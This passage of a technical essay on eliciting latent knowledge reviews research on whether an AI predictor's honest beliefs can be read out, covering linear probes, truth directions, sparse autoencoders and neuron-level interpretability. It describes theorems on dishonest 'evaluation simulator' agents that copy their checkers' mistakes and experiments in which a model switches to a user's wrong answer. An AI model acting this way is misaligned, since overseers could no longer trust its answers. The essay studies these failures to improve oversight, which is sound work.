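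The opposite simplification is to assume that no translation is needed. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but have extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it receives. One diagram describes the real environment, and another, with the same variables, describes what the agent believes about it. Their main definitions are:

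- **Latent.** A variable is latent for someone who has no direct access to it when making a decision. Eliciting latent knowledge is about variables that are latent for the people asking.
- **Truthful.** The answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* really has the value *y*.
- **Honest.** The answer *y* is honest if, given what the agent observes, it believes no other value of *Y* to be more probable.
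- **Robustly capable.** An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy, as measured by its training score, however conditions in the environment change.

If the predictor gives the diamond a 5% chance of being there, the honest answer is "gone", even if the diamond is still there. But the definition leaves out degrees of confidence. An agent that gave the diamond a 60% chance of being there would honestly answer "there", and the owner would not hear about the 40% chance of theft.

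Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest answers are also truthful if the agent is capable and informed enough. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honesty, but people can reward only what they believe to be true. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the people or system checking the answers make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest, because copying the mistakes earns a higher score. Another of their theorems covers checkers who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then still produce an agent that gives the answers the checkers would approve. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is one example.

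So the problem in the vault would remain even if the predictor used the same concepts as its owner. The paper has no theorem about when an honest translation exists, because shared variables make translation unnecessary. Friedl and colleagues say it is unclear what honesty would mean for a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, and it applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone and doesn't favour any of several equally capable agents. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's activations, or penalties that fall more heavily on the human simulator than on the direct translator.

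## How far trained networks represent human concepts

The breaker can win with a network that nobody has trained, but real networks may be easier to translate. Researchers have found human concepts inside many of them. How much this helps with translation depends on whether a network uses the concept or only contains enough information for someone else to work it out.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

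The usual tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use one to estimate the probability *p* that a statement is true:

*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer after the model has processed the statement, *μ* is their average over the training examples, and *w* is the list of weights. Suppose there are only two activations, one 2 above its average and the other 1 below. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which σ turns into a probability of 92%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers often call a concept they can read this way a direction.

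A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. It doesn't show that the network computed the information, because the activations may carry over something obvious from the input. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, a predictor's activations might encode the camera's serial number even though no later step uses it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures the first problem with a baseline that has no access to the network. It predicts the same labels from simple facts about the input, such as which short strings of letters a text contains. The probe then gets credit only for what it adds:

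share of the gap closed = (probe − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The best possible score in the board game Othello is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg assumes it is also 1 elsewhere. The table uses these values for some well-known results from 2022 to 2024. The New York scores are shares of variation explained, and the others are accuracies.

| What the probe reads | Baseline | Probe | Share of the gap closed |
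|---|---|---|---|
| Where places in New York City are (two sizes of Llama-2) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | Almost none |
| Othello discs, as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | None |
| Othello discs, as mine, the opponent's or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | Over 90% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little room to tell |

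The conversations used to probe for user attributes came from role-played users whose words revealed those attributes. The probes' success is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the attributes, though it may. The evidence from probes for the locations of places is stronger. A place's name alone predicts 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide and 46% within the United States, and the published probes account for 63–77% of the remaining variation.

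### Changing the board inside a network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which started this line of work, trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Non-linear probes read the board from the model's activations with a 1.7% error rate, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear probes did little better than chance.

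Linear probes failed at first because researchers had labelled the Othello discs black or white, while the network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. Converting between the two also requires knowing whose turn it is, since a disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. This is a parity code with two inputs, which a linear probe can't decode. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", and linear probes then worked. They had resolved a small ontology mismatch by finding another human concept that fitted the network better.

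To test whether the network uses the board, researchers intervene:

1. Give the network a list of moves, and read the board from its activations.
2. Change the activations so that the probe reads a different board, for example with one disc flipped.
3. Let the network finish, and check whether its predicted moves are legal on the new board.

The input stays the same, so only the altered activations can explain a change in the moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats such changes as strong evidence that the network uses an internal stand-in for the board.

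In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on 20 million games of ordinary Othello and 20 million games of a variant. One variant has a different starting position and different legal moves, and players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. To intervene, they added five times the probe's weights for the new state to the activations in all eight layers (*h* → *h* + 5*w*). The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means identical. Yet the directions from ordinary Othello changed the network's moves in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions did.

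Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03 until the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, which raised it to 0.98. The network had therefore learned much the same board in both versions, although the same procedure gave 0.68 for shuffled directions, so fitting a rotation can produce considerable agreement by itself.

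Results from chess are less clear. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess moves and had adversaries choose legal moves to lead each network into an illegal reply. Every network could be made to reply illegally, and the most effective adversary succeeded in at least 97% of games against each network trained on random games. Another adversary tried to maximize the errors in the board position that a linear probe read from the network. If the networks relied on that board position, this should have caused many illegal moves. Against the 12 networks trained on random games, however, it caused illegal moves less often than an adversary that moved at random.

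Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks. But they probed only the last layer, where almost no computation remains, so the networks might still use a board represented in an earlier layer. Similarly, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could decode the opponent's coming moves in another chess network, but that interventions gave no conclusive evidence that the network relied on them.

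### Truth directions in language models

Truth would be the most convenient concept to find for eliciting latent knowledge. If a language model had one direction for "this is true", a reporter could read it for any question. Researchers score probes for truth by how often they rank a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0.

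In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, each on one of five kinds of example: statements true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, or within a work of fiction, and descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. Each probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

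The probes did much worse when the model flattered its user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and gave a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these cases. A probe trained on every kind, including the flattery, did well on all of them.

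Some of these switches may not be lies. Someone may sincerely change their mind after hearing from a person with a doctorate in the subject, and a truth probe should not report that as a lie. But if the model still believed its first answer, a reporter trained on ordinary facts almost entirely failed to detect this. Adding labelled examples of the difficult case solved the problem, but the vault's owner has no such examples.

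The training that turns a model into a chatbot may contribute. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattery in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. If this holds generally, a reporter trained before chat training could become less reliable afterward.

A direction can also be easy to read without helping the model answer. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured the ratio of a right answer's probability to a wrong answer's on each of 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of data raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the direction that worked across all kinds lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, so they are only weak evidence about what the model uses.

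Results also depend on which layer researchers probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using examples such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward, but those from layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all sentences with "not". They had presumably learned to detect whether the city and the country belonged together. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence.

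Probes transferred poorly to some other statements even in later layers. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on the same task scored 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct before presenting it, the direction for simple facts turned almost at right angles to the original one. The study covers only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave more consistently. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, though it questions whether every model has a truth direction.

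The experiments with simple facts also can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because a well-informed person would give the true answer about the location of a city or the meaning of a Spanish word.

### Whether different networks converge

If networks tended to learn the same representation of the world however they were trained, researchers might be able to reuse one translation for many networks. Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this proposal is unclear, because the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so nothing can converge on them in the sense the proposal requires. Researchers can still test whether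 networks are becoming more alike.

The main evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. They found that stronger language models scored higher.

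Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pictures to choose neighbours from. With 1,024 pictures, one pair of models scored 0.135, or slightly more than one shared neighbour in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

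When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten, the score for agreement between image and language models stayed steady as the collection grew. The two types of model therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. For example, given enough pictures of cars, the image model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks one of the same make.

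Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem with measures that compare all the pictures at once. Networks with more activations per layer score higher by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and used the resulting scores to set a new zero point. For one widely used measure, this reduced the correlation between the score and the strength of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure, but with ten neighbours out of 1,024, that measure detects only the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues also found.

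The trend has partly survived the criticism. Koepke and colleagues reported that recent language models no longer followed it on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to poor captions. With careful human-written descriptions, agreement with an image model rose with general knowledge across 21 language models (a correlation of 0.66), but not significantly with mathematical ability. The highest agreement scores between image and language models exceeded 0.3, well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

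Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the agreement, while the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120. The remaining dimensions also carry some information. Koepke and colleagues found that image models organise fine detail in similar ways to one another, as do language models, but the two types differ from each other. This matters for the vault because a video of a diamond and a video of a perfect fake belong to the same broad category. Two networks could share every such category and still represent the difference between the two videos in unrelated ways.

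### Translating without matched examples

Models of the same type can be similar enough to translate between without a dictionary. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a model summarises a text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained translators between pairs of embedding models, using a million short texts for each model and no text in common. Three of the training requirements do most of the work:

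- A second network that learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones should fail.
- Translating an embedding and then translating it back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve how similar any two texts are.

To test a translator, they translated one model's embedding of a text and checked whether the other model's nearest embedding belonged to the same text. The table shows how often it did for four of the model pairs. They had trained the translators on the kind of text in the second and third columns, which is web queries and answers from Wikipedia.

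| Models | Queries and answers, no translation | Queries and answers, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to GTE | 0% | 93% | 96% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last pair matched without a translator. Six of the 20 pairs tested did so at least 99% of the time, and all six involve models built on the same underlying network, BERT. The other 14 are much better evidence that a translation can be found from structure alone. But most of the translators became unreliable on medical records, which differ greatly from their training texts. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

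The approach is less successful when two models have less in common. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried to align models of different types without matched pairs on five datasets. This worked for everyday photographs but failed for the other four, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. They found that alignment needs matched pairs when the structure two models share accounts for little of the variation in their activations. Alignment without matched pairs might also fail for a predictor that has learned unfamiliar physics or social science.

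### Tests that random features pass

Probes look for one concept at a time, while sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features at once. Researchers often score these features by how well a language model can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of features from trained Pythia language models with those from copies with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar.

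One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about its input. A feature that responds only to the word "diamond" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about diamonds. Some tests do pass this control, such as Simon and Zou's, which matches protein features to biological categories.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but randomised part of the autoencoder, either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they are active. Features from these partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 as probes. They scored slightly higher for changing the network's behaviour in a targeted way, at 0.73 against 0.72. An intervention can therefore have the intended effect without acting on a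 feature that the autoencoder learned in training.

A direction can pass both kinds of test for the wrong reason. Suppose the predictor has two activations. The first is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is gone, but no later step uses it. The second is 0 on every input researchers try, although changing it would affect later steps. The predictor bases its forecast on another copy of the fact, stored elsewhere.

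A probe that gives both activations a weight of 1 reads the fact perfectly, because the second activation is 0 and adds nothing. Adding the same direction to the activations also changes the forecast, because it makes the second activation nonzero. The predictor uses neither activation to keep track of the diamond, but the researchers might conclude from these results that they had found its variable for the diamond. Changing the two activations separately would reveal the mistake, but this is much harder with thousands of activations than with two.

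### What the explanations leave out

Researchers usually measure how complete a set of features is by the share of variation in the activations that it reproduces:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / total variance)

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether explained variance shows that an autoencoder has found the true features, using artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. If every feature had contributed equally, recovering 8% of them exactly would explain about 8% of the variance. Most of the 71% must therefore have come from a few unusually strong features, or from directions that reproduce the activations well without matching any true feature.

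Even a dictionary with a much better score could omit the fact that the owner needs. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 independent activations, each with a variance of 1, and one more that is 1 during a hidden theft and 0 otherwise. If 1% of the forecasts involve a hidden theft, the extra activation has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A dictionary that reproduced the other 1,000 perfectly and omitted this one would explain about 99.999% of the variance.

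Measuring behaviour has the same weakness. Nikankin and colleagues accounted for 96% of a model's performance on arithmetic, which is a strong result for that task, but if a reporter missed the remaining few per cent of cases, those could be the thefts. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving rare and important cases more weight, but only if they already know which cases those are.

### The cases researchers choose

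Language models are especially likely to represent human concepts because they learn from text in which people describe the world in human terms, and representing what people talk about is very useful for predicting that text. Even two embedding models with very different designs are trained on much the same kind of writing. A model trained to predict video would learn less from human descriptions, and its concepts might be whichever ones make images easiest to predict.

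Networks that learn without human text are therefore more informative. AlphaZero represents many human chess concepts, and the Othello networks learned to represent the board from lists of moves. But people designed both games around a small set of pieces and squares, and any compact account of the moves has to describe those pieces and squares in some form. The results may not extend to networks that model the physical world, which nobody designed around human concepts such as diamonds.

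Researchers also tend to look for concepts they can already name, because they need labels to train a probe. Many successful probes show that many human concepts are present, but not what fraction of a network's concepts they make up. The protein studies come closer to measuring this fraction because they start from the network's features, most of which had no match in the biological databases. The choice of models also biases the evidence, because outside researchers usually have access to the activations only of open models, which are often smaller and older than the most capable systems.

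Even if a network represents and uses the concept "diamond", the representation also has to stay accurate when appearances are misleading. Othello can't test this, because a list of moves always determines the board and so can't give a misleading picture of it. The flattery experiment comes closer, since the model's answer may differ from its belief. In that experiment, the ordinary truth probes scored barely above chance.

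## Whether a network's concepts have a natural grain

Researchers usually list a network's concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations, but the list changes with the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and even with the random seed. If a network had one definite list, researchers could look up the entry for "diamond" and check that a reporter was reading that entry and not a near neighbour such as "looks like a diamond on camera".

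### More features than neurons

Researchers first hoped that each neuron, a single unit of a network, would stand for one concept, but many neurons didn't seem to. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, without keeping the directions at right angles.

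Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is on, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which you can treat as zero. When two features are on, the reading for each is only 0.5, so the packing works best for features that rarely occur together. At least one of the two neurons responds to all three features, so it would confuse anyone who studied it alone.

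A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the packing. It works in two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Here *x* is the network's list of activations, *f* lists how strongly each feature is active, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the table *D* is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is *b* plus a sum of those directions, weighted by *f*. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *a* and *b* to reduce

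loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The penalty *S*(*f*) grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, which is the number of columns in *D*.

### How "gem" stops firing on diamonds

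Anthropic's 2023 study *Towards Monosemanticity* was the first to describe what happens when the dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from that study, in which one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

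Splitting a broad feature into narrower ones might be harmless by itself, like moving to a more detailed map. It becomes a problem when the broad feature remains but stops covering the cases that the narrow features now cover.

Suppose a network represents gems with three perpendicular directions of length 1: *g* for being a gem, *d* for what is specific to diamonds, and *r* for what is specific to rubies. A passage about a diamond produces the activations *g* + *d*, one about a ruby produces *g* + *r*, and one about any other gem produces *g* alone. A layered dictionary has the features *g*, *d* and *r*, so "gem" and "diamond" both fire on a diamond. An absorbing dictionary has the features *g*, *g* + *d* and *g* + *r*. Its "diamond" feature already includes *g*, so only "diamond" fires on a diamond. The table counts the active features over 100 passages.

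| Passages about | Number | Active in the layered dictionary | Active in the absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 40 | "Gem" and "diamond" | "Diamond" |
| Rubies | 30 | "Gem" and "ruby" | "Ruby" |
| Other gems | 30 | "Gem" | "Gem" |
| Total active features | | 170 | 100 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every passage with zero squared error, so only the penalty differs, and the absorbing dictionary has the lower one however small λ is. Its penalty is also lower if we add up the strengths of the features instead of counting them. If every column of *D* has length 1, a diamond takes a total strength of 2 in the layered dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, in the absorbing one. TopK has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its *k* places for another feature.

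The encoder can easily produce this behaviour by computing "gem" as the reading along *g* minus the readings along *d* and *r*, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for a diamond or a ruby and 1 for an emerald. "Gem" then fires on 30 of the 100 passages about gems. Researchers usually judge a feature by reading passages where it fires. Those passages are all about gems, so the researchers would have no reason to suspect that 70 were missing. A reporter that used this feature to answer "Is there a gem in the room?" would say no whenever the gem was a diamond. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites a case from language models, where a feature for words that start with L can fail to fire on "lion" because "lion" has a feature of its own.

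The network has lost no information here. A reading along *g* gives 1 for every gem, and a probe trained on labelled gems would find *g*.

The same pressure can fuse unrelated features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so the penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

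### Is any dictionary size the right one?

If bigger dictionaries only divided features more finely, researchers might still hope to reach features that couldn't be divided further. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They tested for completeness and atomicity in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using eight dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features.

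To test whether a dictionary was complete, researchers moved features into it one at a time from a larger dictionary. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something, and if it got worse, the same thing was now represented twice. The similarity between the directions of features in the two dictionaries predicted fairly well which would happen, with a dividing line at about 0.7. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the dictionary half its size.

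To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" was trained to reconstruct 49,152 directions from 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

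The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones are not atomic. The basic directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the larger dictionary's features, so a good deal of "Einstein" is missing from its parts. The missing portion may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A direction can also be mathematically equal to a sum of others even though the network never computes the parts separately. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

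Some concepts may have no natural number of features. Some language models, for example, do addition by representing the last digit of a number as a position on a circle. An autoencoder could describe the whole circle with a few features that combine to give any position, or with ten features that are each active over their own short stretch. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls the second pattern "tiling" and reports that, with artificial data, the number of features allowed to be active at once largely determines which pattern appears. A count of the features would then largely reflect the autoencoder's settings.

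### The same network, a different random start

Paulo and Belrose kept the dictionary size fixed and varied only the random initialization. They trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by its column in *D* and by its row in *E* gave the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

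By this definition, the two runs shared 42% of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no partner in any of the other eight. The share of features in common fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would probably not have learned that the network's activations could be divided the way the first one divided them.

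In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the test is more lenient because it compares only the columns of *D*, and the model is different.

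Removing stable features hurt the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even four times as many. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. They also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, of which 80 pointed in varied directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a direction learned in the plane came back in only about a quarter of the runs. The psychologists who could rotate verbal and mathematical ability into each other had the same problem, since the data determine the plane but not how to draw its axes.

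Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can produce easily described features, as earlier work on random networks found, but few of those features reappeared when the random start changed. A feature that recurs in a trained network therefore probably reflects something the network learned.

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of word fragments on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A feature for hidden thefts from the vault would also fire rarely, so researchers who trust only recurring features might discard it along with the punctuation features.

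### Nested dictionaries and other repairs

One proposed fix is to order the features and require the first few to give the best reconstruction they can without the rest. In the gem example, suppose "gem" comes first and is used alone to reconstruct a diamond. If it does not fire, the squared error of this partial reconstruction is 2, because both *g* and *d* are missing. If it fires, only *d* is missing and the error is 1. Firing adds one active feature to the full dictionary, which carries a penalty of λ, so training favors firing "gem" on diamonds whenever λ is below 1. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which such an ordering made features more consistent between runs.

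The nested method that they tested themselves, HierarchicalTopK, works differently. It asks for a good reconstruction from the strongest active feature, then from the strongest few, and so on. This doesn't obviously discourage absorption. With one feature allowed, the absorbing dictionary reconstructs a diamond perfectly and the layered one cannot. But it did make features more stable, at some cost in accuracy:

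| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

The oldest design is by far the most stable but the least accurate. More training doesn't close the gap for TopK, where the unstable share levels off at about 8% even after training on ten billion word fragments.

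Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that recurred most often, and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary was about as accurate as an ordinary one and much more stable. Some of its features drifted back towards less repeatable directions during this training, apparently because those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling also selects for features that every run learns easily, so if every run absorbs "gem" into "diamond" in the same way, the pooled dictionary will too.

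### The case for neurons

All these choices arise because researchers train a second model to describe the first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples of superposition and now thinks the field misread them.

Part of the evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image network behind many of those examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. When the network was retrained with later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of them. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

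In language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some jobs look unrelated until you watch them develop in training and see the connection. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which contains no "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation you count and on what you consider a single job.

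In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Earlier that year, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

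*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them stood for something related to the fact.

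They read these outputs with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a linear map fitted separately for each layer. It expresses a neuron's contribution in words from the model's vocabulary. This works for a concept like "John", but a concept with no human counterpart would also come out as a list of familiar words.

### Replies to the neuron results

According to the same *Media Monitor* summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

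The most detailed reply concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each word fragment to a few of its many sub-networks, and they did not alter the one sub-network that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed for each word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

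This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, but it means that a full account of how a large model chose one word might take hundreds of thousands of descriptions, even if every description were clear. A reporter that answers one question about a diamond would need far fewer, unless "diamond" is one of the human variables that depend on a large share of the network.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one aim of the field was to anticipate behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description drawn from ordinary text may say little about such situations. There is contrary evidence from an older network as well. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, the main directions of variation gave more complete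 and more understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet might have architectural faults like those Cammarata blames in InceptionV1, but nobody has shown this.

Neurons do have one clear advantage over a learned dictionary. They are part of the network, so two research groups that study the same network study the same neurons. Ordinary training also has no penalty on the number of active neurons, so the pressure that keeps "gem" from activating in an autoencoder does not apply to them directly.

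Neurons don't supply a natural grain. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds, so feature splitting occurs in the network itself. Even if each neuron has one function, a human concept may need many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen from their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

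### Reading "diamond" without a list

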